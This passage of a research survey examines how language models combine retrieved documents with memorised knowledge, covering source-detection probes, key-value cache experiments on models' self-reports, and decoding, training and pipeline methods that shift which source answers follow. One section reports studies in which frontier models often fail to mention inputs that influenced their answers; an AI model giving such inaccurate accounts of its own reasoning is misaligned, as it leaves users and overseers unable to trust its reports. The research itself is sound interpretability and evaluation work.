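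But a probe that detected only names repeated from the passage would also do well when memory and document disagree, and so would a text search. The source is harder to identify when they agree, as with the old web page that gives 14 June, and the experiments include no answers of this kind whose source is known. Researchers could label some by making small edits like those Abbas and colleagues made. They would change the date by a few days, record whether the answer changed to match, and then apply the probe to the original run. These labels would be approximate, since an edit can change which source the model uses.

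Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's classifications with the models' mistakes. When a model had memorised the fact and the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were wrong up to 70% more often than the others. When a model hadn't memorised the fact and the passage contained it, answers that the probe attributed to memory were wrong about 30% more often.

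The second figure is surprisingly low. A model can hardly recall a fact it doesn't know, so nearly all answers that really came from memory should have been wrong. Yet many of the answers the probe attributed to memory must have been right, unless the other answers were wrong at least 70% of the time. Those right answers had probably come from the passage. The link between source and error is therefore real but hard to measure with this probe. Many answers from the appropriate source were also wrong.

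### ReDeEP's scores for reading and recall

An older approach uses attention heads to estimate how much a model uses the retrieved documents, and feed-forward layers to estimate how much it uses memorised knowledge. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) defined a context score for the first and a knowledge score for the second.

A head's context score is based on the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives most weight. It is the cosine similarity between the average of those tokens' final-layer vectors and the final-layer vector of the token being written, so it is 1 if the two point in the same direction. A feed-forward layer's knowledge score is higher the more the layer changes the token probabilities, which are computed from the running sum just before and just after the layer.

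If $E_{l,h}(t)$ is the context score of head $h$ in layer $l$ at token $t$, and $P_l(t)$ is the knowledge score of layer $l$, the detector computes

$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_l(t) - \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_{l,h}(t)$$

and averages $H$ over the answer. $F$ and $A$ are the layers and heads whose scores correlate best with errors, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights fitted to labelled examples. If the scores work as intended, a recalled deadline of 17 May would have a high $H$ and a copied 20 September a low one.

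In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on supported answers from RAGTruth than on answers with unsupported claims. The better version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, depending on the model. RAGTruth's labels show whether the document supports each claim, not where the model got it, and the method assumes that the document is correct.

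There is also reason to doubt that the second score measures recall. It was higher when the model didn't know the answer and made something up than when it knew the answer. A measure of recall should presumably be higher when the model knows the answer.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) make a related criticism in *LUMINA*, that nobody had checked whether ReDeEP's scores reflect the use of either source. In their retest, ReDeEP scored 0.73 to 0.81 on RAGTruth and 0.68 to 0.79 on HalluRAG. On HalluRAG, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty beat ReDeEP for all three models tested, and their own detector scored above 0.9. The detector compares the model's output probabilities given real documents with those given random ones, and measures how late in the network the final token becomes the top prediction. They checked that these signals change as expected, for example when they remove the documents,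 but only on average over many tokens.

Long reports were harder still. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ReDeEP's scores identified false citations in reports based on up to 15 documents. The scores had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, compared with 0.74 for the best version of FACTUM's own method. Dassen and colleagues also found that feed-forward layers changed the running sum more at correct citations than at false ones, whereas ReDeEP associates strong feed-forward activity with errors. Both findings could hold, because Dassen and colleagues measured the size of the change at the citation number, while ReDeEP measures changes in token probabilities throughout the answer. Still, strong feed-forward activity is not a reliable sign of an unsupported claim.

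A model that reads the text does better than probes on internal states if the aim is only to check whether the documents support an answer. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on the internal vectors of Qwen3-4B with the same model fine-tuned as a judge. On the three parts of RAGTruth, the judge reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 and the best probe 0.83 to 0.88. Other models had written those answers, which put the probes at a disadvantage, but the judge also scored higher when Qwen3-4B had written the answers itself (0.87 against 0.78).

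None of these comparisons used conflicts in which the source of each claim was known. *CoRect* (2026) studied conflicts and reports that deep feed-forward layers can override retrieved evidence, but its method corrects answers and does not detect their source.

### The key-value cache

Asking the model is simpler than any of these methods. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, looked for such a cause by editing what a model stores while it answers.

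When an attention head looks back at earlier tokens, it uses two vectors for each of them, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight the token receives, and the value is the information the head brings in. If $q$ is the vector with which the current token searches, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $m$ is the length of the keys, the head's output is built from

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m}}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{m}}}.$$

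The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software computes them once and saves them in the key-value cache. Each token's keys and values depend on the token and the text before it, so the word "Paris" has different stored vectors after a sentence about France than after one about snow.

These vectors can hold information that is not in the words. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model processed a block of text containing a five-digit code and then some unrelated text. A probe on the keys and values of the unrelated text recovered the digits with 60% to 70% accuracy.

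### Three explanations of a source report

Afendulev and colleagues gave four OLMo and Qwen3 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) a one-sentence document and a question about a simple fact. They told the models to follow the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted the model's knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer came from "context" or "knowledge".

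| Document | Answer | Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

They considered three explanations of how a model produces this report:

- It looks at the document again and checks whether the answer is there.
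- It compares the answer with its own knowledge.
- It uses a trace that the earlier computation left in the cache.

To test the first, they altered the cache after the model had answered and before they asked for the source. In some runs they deleted the document's part of the cache, and in others they replaced it with the stored vectors of a different document. No report changed in any of the four models. A model that had answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" after they replaced its document with one about Canada, although it could quote the new document word for word.

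Next, they copied the keys and values of the question and answer from one run into another. Both runs had the same question and answer, "Paris", but one had a document about France and the other had an irrelevant document. The model's report always changed to match the run that supplied the keys and values. The receiving run's words and document stayed the same, so neither of the first two explanations is sufficient. The third fits, although the trace may depend on how the model processed the document and on what it knew.

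Copying only the question's vectors was less reliable. On runs with a false document, it changed every report from "context" to "knowledge" in the larger OLMo model, but only 14% of them in the larger Qwen model. The trace seems to be split between the question and the answer, in proportions that vary by model.

The results were nearly as clear on Wikipedia paragraphs adapted from DYNAMICQA. Reports stayed the same when the document changed in at least 98.4% of cases, and they followed the copied vectors in 97.2% to 100%.

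### Steering the report

The researchers then tried to change the report without copying another run. For each layer $l$, they calculated the average difference $\delta_l$ between the values stored after a supporting document and those stored after an irrelevant one. They added or subtracted a multiple of it after the model had answered:

$$v'_l = v_l \pm s\,\delta_l.$$

At strength $s = 1$, the edit is as large as the average natural difference. They fitted the directions on some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested them on others, such as authors and composers. The table gives the percentage of reports that changed in the two smaller models at strengths 1, 2 and 3.

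| Document and intended change | OLMo 7B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant fact, to "context" | 43 / 100 / 100 | 5 / 100 / 100 |
| Neutral sentence, to "context" | 13 / 89 / 100 | 0 / 2 / 100 |
| False fact, to "knowledge" | 0 / 61 / 100 | 13 / 100 / 100 |
| True fact, to "knowledge" | 0 / 47 / 99 | 0 / 97 / 100 |

Random edits of the same size changed at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths. At the natural strength, though, even the fitted direction usually failed to change the report, so steering alone doesn't show that ordinary reports depend on that direction.

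A second test, which used keys as well as values, is stronger evidence. The researchers copied only the part of another run's vectors that lay along the fitted directions, without amplifying it. This changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and all of them in Qwen. Copying everything except that part changed almost no reports.

The same value directions also affected the answer when the researchers applied them while the model was answering. When the models were told to use the document, steering towards memory changed 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's version to the memorised one. The state behind the report therefore seems connected to the choice of source, but less closely than to the report.

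### Whether the trace records use or availability

These experiments show what a model's report depends on, but not how often such reports are true. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs with the expected answer and the expected report. This filter makes sense for finding a cause, because every edit starts from a known state. In most conditions it excluded at most 8% of runs, but those excluded include the cases in which a model misreports its source.

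In the remaining runs, a reader could have predicted the report from the text alone. The report was "context" if the document was about the subject of the question and "knowledge" otherwise, and the instructions specified which source to use in each case. For example, when the document says that Paris is the capital of France, the expected report is "context", but the model also knew this and may have recalled it. The trace could therefore record that a relevant document was available without recording whether the model used it.

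A follow-up on the two smaller models kept the false document but changed the instructions, telling the model either to trust the document or to prefer its own knowledge. Both the answers and the reports switched as expected for 48% of facts in OLMo and 78% in Qwen. A model can therefore report "knowledge" even with a relevant document in its input, so the document's availability can't fully explain the reports. However, the reports may just have followed the new instructions.

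Afendulev and colleagues also calculated steering directions from these runs. With a false document, the directions changed 72% of OLMo's "context" reports and all of Qwen's to "knowledge". The directions were much less effective at producing "context" reports. The answers also differed between the two sets of instructions, so the directions may partly encode the answer instead of its source, a possibility the researchers leave open.

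### How accurate reports are

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Did the Model Use That?*, mainly with answers suggested by a user. They asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not adopted it, or gave that answer in at least three of the repeats.

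Reports were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model mentions an influential suggestion and how often it correctly leaves out a non-influential one. A model that always gives the same report scores 0.5. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and nine of them mentioned at most 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 mentioned 55% of them but also mentioned 23% of the non-influential ones, which gives the top score of $(0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66$.

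The researchers fine-tuned four open models on the models' own answers, correcting only the final statement about what each answer relied on. This raised balanced accuracy considerably, to between 0.85 and 0.90. The training included retrieved passages, and some of the improvement carried over to inputs with two conflicting pieces of information. Training on user suggestions alone made reports about other kinds of information worse.

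This test measures whether the model needed the passage's information to answer, which is different from where the answer came from. If a model has memorised that Paris is the capital of France but copies "Paris" from a passage, Zhou and colleagues would count the passage as non-influential.

A model may also report its source correctly by guessing from the text, without access to its internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted the internal balance between a memorised answer and a contradicting one. The models chose the correct category out of three in 42% to 54% of cases. Simple classifiers that saw only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well, at 48% to 57%. The copying experiment in *Context or Knowledge* avoids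 this problem because the words stay the same while the report changes.

### Testing reports on long mixed answers

None of this work asks a model to report the source of each claim in a long answer. A good test would have to establish the sources independently, and could combine methods that already exist:

1. Record what the model remembers about each claim, then have it write a long answer from documents that agree with some of these memories, contradict others and leave some out.
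2. Find the source of each claim by making small changes to the documents and generating the answer several times. Set aside claims whose source varies.
3. Ask for the source of every claim, allowing "both" and "unsure", and keep all runs, including those with unexpected answers.
4. Give a second model the documents and the answer, and ask it to guess the sources from the text alone.

The reports would be informative only if they were more accurate than the second model's guesses. Balanced accuracy would be the right score, since remembered claims are rare. In the bookseller's case, the source of the 17 May date is easy to guess because the notice doesn't mention stalls. A harder version would use a notice that states the four-week rule, which the model also remembers. If the model reached a deadline of 23 August by combining the new opening date with the remembered rule, the answer options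 need to include "both".

Experimenters should also vary when they ask the model about its sources. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell items they had produced from items they had been given. Accuracy was nearly perfect within a single trial, but after a delay the pattern reversed and models did better on the items they had been given. A model might therefore misreport the source of its first sentence even if it correctly reports the source of its last.

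Researchers could also take the stored vectors for one sentence from a run with the same words but a different source, copy them into the original run, and ask the model again where each claim came from. If only the report for that sentence changed, the model would have a separate trace of the source for each claim. If all the reports changed together, the trace would cover the whole answer, and asking the model could not reveal which parts of a mixed answer came from memory.

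## Methods that change which source the model uses

Developers can change how much a model relies on documents versus memory in four places: the prompt, the step that picks each token, the model's weights, and the software around the model. Most of the methods make the model favour the document, but a few can also favour memory or show the reader both answers. Nearly all the tests score one fact per question, so they provide little evidence on whether a method reduces silent mixing in longer answers.

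### Rewording the prompt

In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented the document as a person's statement and asked the model for that person's opinion. The prompt about the fair would be "Bob said, 'The Eskermouth Book Fair opens on 20 September.' When does the fair open in Bob's opinion?" They reasoned that a model can't answer a question about someone's opinion from general knowledge, so it has to use the statement.

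The test used GPT-3.5, passages with swapped names, and only questions that the model had answered correctly closed-book. The memorisation ratio was 35.2% with an ordinary question, 16.6% when the question ended "based on the given text", 11.0% when it asked for Bob's opinion, and 9.1% when it asked for Bob's opinion and the prompt included a written instruction.

Worked examples helped only if they contained false facts. With up to 16 examples based on altered passages, the ratio fell to 7.0% for the ordinary question and 3.0% when the opinion and instruction were used together. With examples based on the original passages, the ratio for the ordinary question rose to 53.3%. The original passages usually agree with the model's memory, so these examples probably don't teach the model to prefer the document.

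All these gains are in how often models follow false documents. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested the combined opinion and instruction prompt on Llama 3 8B, using real passages that corrected the model's closed-book answers. The prompt lowered the average share of replies with the memorised answer from 10.9% to 7.9%, but it also lowered the share with the document's answer, from 63.4% to 55.6%.

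For long answers, a plain instruction to use only the provided context may work better. It almost eliminated claims from outside that context in the small test by Tao and colleagues, and would probably remove the 17 May deadline from the bookseller's answer. It would also remove the four-week rule, so the bookseller would not learn about 23 August.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding changes how the software picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, ran the model twice per token, once with the document and once without. If $z_{\text{with}}$ and $z_{\text{without}}$ are a token's scores in the two runs, its new score is

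$$(1 + a)\, z_{\text{with}} - a\, z_{\text{without}}.$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the change, and $a = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. The formula favours tokens that the document made more likely and penalises tokens that were likely anyway. Here is an invented example for the opening date of the fair, with $a = 0.5$:

| Next token | Score with the notice | Score without it | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
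| 20 (document) | 2.0 | 0 | $1.5 \times 2.0 - 0.5 \times 0 = 3.0$ |
| 14 (memory) | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.5 \times 2.5 - 0.5 \times 4.0 = 1.75$ |

With ordinary decoding, "14" is about 1.6 times as likely as "20". With the new scores, "20" is about 3.5 times as likely as "14". The formula does not depend on whether the notice is right, so a false notice with the same wording would have the same effect.

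On passages with swapped names, the method raised the share of answers that matched the document from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B, an early model without instruction training. The instruction-trained Flan-T5 11B improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the original passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

Shi and colleagues also tested the method on summarising news articles. On one dataset, LLaMA-30B's score for factual consistency with the article rose from 76.8 to 87.8. This is some evidence that the method reduces unsupported additions in text longer than a single fact. But a model can summarise an article without using memorised knowledge, so the test can't show whether the method also removes useful knowledge.

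Context-aware decoding can override a memory that the document contradicts, but not one about something the document leaves out. It would probably not correct the bookseller's deadline, because the notice contains nothing about stalls. Both runs include the answer written so far, so both contain "20 September" when the model reaches the deadline, and the notice may barely affect the scores at that point. If a token has the same score $z$ in both runs, its new score is $(1 + a)z - az = z$, so an outdated deadline that was the most probable continuation stays the most probable.

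### Setting the strength for each token

Context-aware decoding with a fixed strength can reduce accuracy when the two sources agree. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) inserted Llama 3 70B's own closed-book answers into passages so that there was no conflict. Context-aware decoding with $a = 1$ reduced accuracy on these passages from 88.2% to 64.0%. The model's scores with and without the passage still differ slightly in such cases, and the formula amplifies the differences.

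AdaCAD instead calculates a new strength for each token from how much the document changes the model's probabilities. If $p$ and $r$ are the probabilities with and without the document, and $m$ is their average, the strength is their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_v r(v) \log_2 \frac{r(v)}{m(v)}.$$

The strength is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no possible token in common. Suppose the model gives June a probability of 0.9 and September 0.1 without the notice, but June 0.1 and September 0.9 with it. The strength is then about 0.53. If the old web page leaves the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, the strength is 0.

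| Decoding method (Llama 3 70B) | Swapped names | Passages that agree with memory | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% | 69.9% |
| Context-aware, $a = 1$ | 79.6% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% | 74.6% |

AdaCAD avoids most of the harm but also loses more than half of the gain. Its lead also depends on the share of questions that contain a conflict, which is half here. By these figures, AdaCAD beats ordinary decoding only if more than about 14% of questions contain a conflict, and the fixed strength does so only above about 46%. This calculation treats the document's answer as always correct.

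Results on five question sets without planted conflicts fit this calculation. Llama 3 8B averaged 62.9% with ordinary decoding and 62.6% with AdaCAD. Context-aware decoding averaged 59.2%, even with its strength tuned for each set.

AdaCAD did better on summaries. For long text, Wang and colleagues set a minimum strength of 0.3, because the document initially changed the probabilities very little. On summaries of meetings and interviews, AdaCAD raised Llama 3 70B's factual consistency score from 76.7 to 85.1, while the fixed strength raised it to 83.9. These methods need the model's token scores, which many commercial providers don't release.

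CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), can push answers towards either source. It compares the model's uncertainty (entropy) with and without the document, and intervenes only at tokens where the document makes the model less certain. There, the new score of a token is

$$\alpha \log r + (1 - \alpha) \log \frac{p}{r} = (1 - \alpha) \log p + (2\alpha - 1) \log r,$$

where $p$ and $r$ are again its probabilities with and without the document. At $\alpha = 1$ only the prediction from memory counts, and at $\alpha = 0$ only the change caused by the document. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the second term disappears, which leaves the tokens in their ordinary order. A larger $\alpha$ therefore favours memory, whereas a larger $a$ in context-aware decoding favours the document.

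With swapped names, Llama 3 8B's memorisation ratio was 43.5% under ordinary decoding, 9.9% at $\alpha = 0$ and 71.9% at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0$, 82.4% of replies contained one of the two expected answers when the method changed only selected tokens, compared with 53.8% when it changed every token.

CK-PLUG can also set $\alpha$ automatically. If $H_p$ and $H_r$ are the entropies with and without the document, it uses

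$$\alpha = \frac{H_p}{H_r + H_p}.$$

Because the method acts only when $H_p$ is larger than $H_r$, this $\alpha$ is always above 0.5. The automatic version can therefore only move the scores towards memory, the opposite direction from AdaCAD. This helps when the document is unreliable but hurts when the memory is outdated.

CK-PLUG also misses conflicts in which the document makes the model confident in a different answer. Suppose the model gives June a probability of 0.9 and September 0.1 without the notice, but June 0.05 and September 0.95 with it. The entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.29 bits, so it treats the token as free of conflict.

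The automatic version improved most results on six kinds of task, usually by a small amount. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy on questions that require combining several documents rose from 43.1% to 46.7%. On the long explanations in ELI5, word overlap with a reference answer rose from 14.0 to 14.8. Word overlap doesn't measure whether an explanation contains an outdated claim, so the ELI5 gain is not evidence of less silent mixing. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) further refine this family of methods.

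### Training the model to give both answers

In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give one answer from the passage and another from memory. They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on Natural Questions, using several versions of each question.

| Passage in training | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
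| Edited to say Brazil | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty or unrelated | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

With swapped names, the answer from the passage matched the altered passage in 84.9% of cases, compared with 66.8% after ordinary training. Accuracy on the original passages fell slightly, from 79.3% to 78.1%. A model trained on the same examples to give only the passage's answer did just as well, so the improvement comes from the examples. The second answer is useful because it can reveal a conflict to the reader.

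However, the second answer doesn't come purely from memory, because its accuracy depends on the passage. It was 31.1% with an empty passage, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with the original. Training encourages this dependence, because the two answers in the training data are identical whenever the passage is unedited. In one example, the "memory" answer to a question about a man in a reality show changed from Scott Disick to Kanye West when the researchers changed only the name in the passage.

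The model also relied heavily on answers from its fine-tuning data. When it was given an empty passage, the answers it gave from memory were correct for only 7.4% of questions whose answers had not appeared in the training set.

Even so, this output format comes closer to what the bookseller needs than a single answer does. Neeman and colleagues tested only short answers, but if the format worked for longer ones, 17 May would appear under the memory heading instead of beside the notice's date. The model would still have to combine the new opening date with the four-week rule, which DisentQA does not train it to do.

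### Training the model to prefer the document

Other methods train the model to give a single answer that follows the document. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses pairs of replies to a question that comes with a false document, and trains the model to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The reasoning in the preferred reply follows the document to the false answer, while the reasoning in the rejected reply follows the real facts to the true answer. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, on synthetic tasks that also include documents contradicting common sense.

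ParamMute combines training with switching off eight of the model's feed-forward layers. Huang and colleagues measured the share of units active in each feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, both for answers that agreed with a document and for answers that contradicted it. More units were active for the contradicting answers, mainly in layers 20 to 29. They chose the eight layers with the largest difference.

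These answers came from closed-book questions, and the documents were correct. The comparison was therefore between wrong and right memorised answers, not between answers from memory and answers from a document, so the selected layers may be linked to errors as much as to the use of memory.

After switching off the layers, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer $y$ when it had the document. They also added a penalty,

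$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y \mid q, d) + \log P(y \mid q)\bigr),$$

which disappears only when the document makes the correct answer more likely by at least a margin $\gamma$. The model can reduce this penalty either by using the document better or by becoming worse at answering without it.

The next table compares methods on Llama 3 8B. The correct documents are real passages that contradict a wrong answer the model gave without documents, and their results are averaged over six question sets. The false documents come from the question-answering part of ConFiQA, a test that uses altered facts. Each cell gives the percentage of replies with the document's answer, then the percentage with the memorised one.

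| Method | Correct documents | False documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 63.4 / 10.9 | 26.2 / 38.5 |
| Opinion and instruction prompt | 55.6 / 7.9 | 66.2 / 13.7 |
| COIECD, a variant of context-aware decoding | 62.8 / 10.3 | 71.7 / 15.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 / 6.8 | 78.0 / 5.0 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 / 7.0 | 81.8 / 6.2 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 / 6.2 | 81.2 / 3.7 |

Huang and colleagues count following the document as a success in both columns, but the answers in the right column are false, so a user would not want them. Context-DPO increased these false answers by about 56 percentage points, while increasing correct answers in the left column by only about 2 points. ParamMute had the best results with correct documents, although ordinary fine-tuning gave most of that improvement. ParamMute's training also reached 69.5% without switching off any layers, though 7.0% of replies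 then kept the memorised answer, compared with 6.2% for the full method.

ParamMute also made the model worse at answering from memory. With the document, perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, fell from 7.35 to 1.62. Without the document, it rose from 28 to a value the paper reports as infinite. The researchers measured this only on questions the model had already answered wrongly without a document, so the effect on well-learned facts is unknown.

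In the bookseller's case, such a model might drop both the outdated deadline and the four-week rule. Huang and colleagues scored short answers, so their results can't show whether this happens.

### Comparing the sources before answering

The remaining methods add steps around the model to judge which source is more reliable. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, had the model write out what it remembered so that it could compare this with the documents:

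1. The model writes a passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information.
2. The software adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as "own memory" or "external retrieval".
3. The model groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and sets aside irrelevant ones.
4. It proposes an answer for each group, compares their reliability and gives the most reliable one.

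When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, a model wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and one supported Levi. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

The researchers tested Astute RAG with real Google results for about 1,000 questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct on 54.5% without documents, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval and 61.7% with Astute RAG. In 19.2% of cases, the answers with and without documents conflicted and one of them was correct. The answer without documents was correct in 47.4% of these conflicts, so always trusting one source would have worked about half the time. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of them.

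Comparing the model's own passage with the retrieved documents seems to matter more than adding the passage. A simpler method that added a passage from memory without this comparison scored 53.6%, below ordinary retrieval. This fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that models favour passages written by a model. The source labels mattered less, since removing them lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro only from 59.2% to 58.6%.

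Choosing one group works badly when several answers are valid. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested Astute RAG on questions about names shared by several people or things, where a good reply gives every valid answer. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from 51.5% with ordinary retrieval to 15.0% with Astute RAG. On questions with one right answer and some misleading documents, accuracy rose from 21.0% to 34.0%.

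Astute RAG's intermediate steps list which passages came from memory and where passages disagree, which is the information needed to prevent silent mixing. The final answer normally leaves this out. Showing readers the groups of passages and their labels would be a simple improvement, though a passage's label still wouldn't prove where each sentence of the answer came from. The method also improved results on the longer answers in ASQA, but the scoring only checked whether expected phrases appeared, so an answer with an extra, outdated claim could still pass.

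TCR (Transparent Conflict Resolution), from *Seeing through the Conflict* by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives the model three scores before it answers. The first measures whether the document is about the same thing as the question, the second measures whether the document and question are factually consistent, and the third measures whether the model can probably answer from memory. A small trained network turns the scores into vectors and places them in front of the model's input.

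On Natural Questions with one web page from Google, TCR scored 54.8% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 51.2% for Astute RAG. The results on deliberate conflicts are hard to interpret because the abstract and the table disagree. According to the abstract, misleading documents overrode correct memories 29.3 percentage points less often with TCR. But in the table, lower values of this measure are marked as better, and TCR's value is much higher than that of ordinary prompting (61.9 against 19.5 in one test). The label may be reversed, but the difference would still not match the abstract.

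Whether the model switches to the document's answer depends largely on the third score. When the score was below 0.3, the model replaced its memorised answer with the document's in about 42% of cases, and when it was above 0.7, in only 4%. This protects well-known facts from bad documents, but it could also preserve a well-learned answer that is now out of date. A model that had firmly memorised 14 June might keep that date despite the organisers' notice.

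The scores are "transparent" to a developer who inspects them, but they don't appear in the answer. TCR also calculates one set of scores for the question and document as a whole, so the scores can't specify a different source for each claim. The bookseller's answer needs the opening date from the document and the four-week rule from memory.

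## Which source should the answer follow?

With most of the methods above, the developer decides in advance whether the model should favour the document or its memory, and that choice applies to every question. Whether it is the right choice depends on what the answer is for. Researchers have defended four positions: follow the document, follow whichever source is more likely to be right, let the task or the user decide, and report both answers with their sources. Here are four cases to test them on.

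| Document | What it contains | What the model has memorised | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company handbook | Staff can carry over 3 days of leave | Many companies allow 5 | How many days can I carry over? |
| Medical page from 2009 | The maximum dose of a drug is 40 mg a day | Regulators later lowered it to 20 mg | How much can I take? |
| Satirical article | People should eat one rock a day | Eating rocks is harmful | Should I eat rocks? |
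| Novel | Lyon is the capital of France | Paris is the capital | What is the French capital in this book? |

*Don't Pick a Winner* reports that in May 2024 a search engine advised people to eat one rock a day and to put glue in pizza sauce. The search engine had taken the first tip from a satirical article and the second from a joke in a forum.

### Following the document

The argument for always following the retrieved document is that people can check documents and replace them when they go out of date, which is also the reason to use retrieval.

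FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark by Ming and colleagues, tests for this behaviour. According to *aiXamine* (2025), it has almost 5,000 questions of three kinds. In some, the context lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In others, two documents disagree and the model should report a conflict. In the rest, the context contradicts common knowledge, for example by stating that wood is magnetic, and the model should answer as if the context were true. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models had particular trouble with the last kind and often answered from common sense instead.

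Following the document works for questions about the handbook and the novel. The handbook sets the rule the employee is asking about, so what the model has memorised about other companies can't refute it. *Thomson* (2026) argues similarly that in legal work a model should decline to answer if the case materials are incomplete and point out contradictions in them. It uses only the first two kinds of FaithEval question, in which a model scores for admitting a gap or a conflict but never for repeating a falsehood.

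The objection to always following the retrieved document is that an answer can match the document and still be false. A model that follows this rule can correctly answer a question about a novel, but it will also give a patient an outdated dose or recommend eating a rock a day if the document does. FaithEval's questions about magnetic wood can't distinguish a model that recognises a hypothetical premise from one that accepts whatever the document says.

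A model also has to work out whether a text asserts a claim. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) found that models struggled when the context only raised a possibility and the right response was to abstain. Taking satire literally is a similar mistake, since a person who understood a satirical article would not report its claim as advice.

### Following the likelier source

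Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue that a model should weigh its confidence in the document against its confidence in its own knowledge. They call this situated faithfulness. To measure it, they ask each question once with a right document and once with a wrong one. If $A_r$ and $A_w$ are the shares of correct answers in the two cases, the score is

$$\frac{A_r + A_w}{2}.$$

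$A_r$ can reach 100%, but Huang and colleagues take the model's closed-book accuracy as the upper limit for $A_w$, because a wrong document doesn't help with a fact the model doesn't know.

In one study, some of the wrong documents were real Reddit posts containing factual errors. GPT-4o mini answered 80.7% of the multiple-choice questions about these errors correctly with no document, but only 12.5% when given the post containing the error. The researchers then warned the model that the document might be wrong and placed the document after the question. Accuracy with wrong posts rose to 79.0%, while accuracy with correct documents fell from 96.0% to 91.5%.

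Across six question sets, the best prompts tested raised the combined score from 51.7% to 69.5% for GPT-4o mini and from 53.9% to 78.1% for GPT-4o. Closed-book accuracy limited these scores to at most 79.5% and 85.4%, respectively. These models are old, but the result shows that they had kept much of the knowledge they weren't using.

The score gives right and wrong documents equal weight, which suits a system in which half the documents are wrong. When more of the documents are right, the warning may cause more errors than it prevents. By the figures above, the warning helps on the Reddit questions unless more than about 94% of documents are right, and on Natural Questions unless more than 86% are.

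This position works well for the satirical article, and for the medical page if the model has firmly memorised the newer dose. It can fail when the model has firmly memorised an outdated answer, such as 14 June for the Eskermouth fair. For the novel, the likelier answer depends on whether the question is about the book or about France.

### Letting the task or the user decide

The right answer can depend on the question, even when the document and the model's memory stay the same. A historian who asks what doctors recommended in 2009 wants 40 mg, while a patient wants the current dose. A reader who asks about the capital in the novel wants Lyon, but one who asks whether the author invented that detail needs to know that the real capital is Paris. The five tasks in the study by Sun and colleagues are based on this reasoning.

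An explicit instruction can settle which source the model should follow, whether the document is a handbook or a novel, and it lets a developer decide for a whole product. For example, a company can tell its assistant to answer leave questions from the handbook alone. But an instruction works only if the model obeys it, and in one study models often failed to do so.

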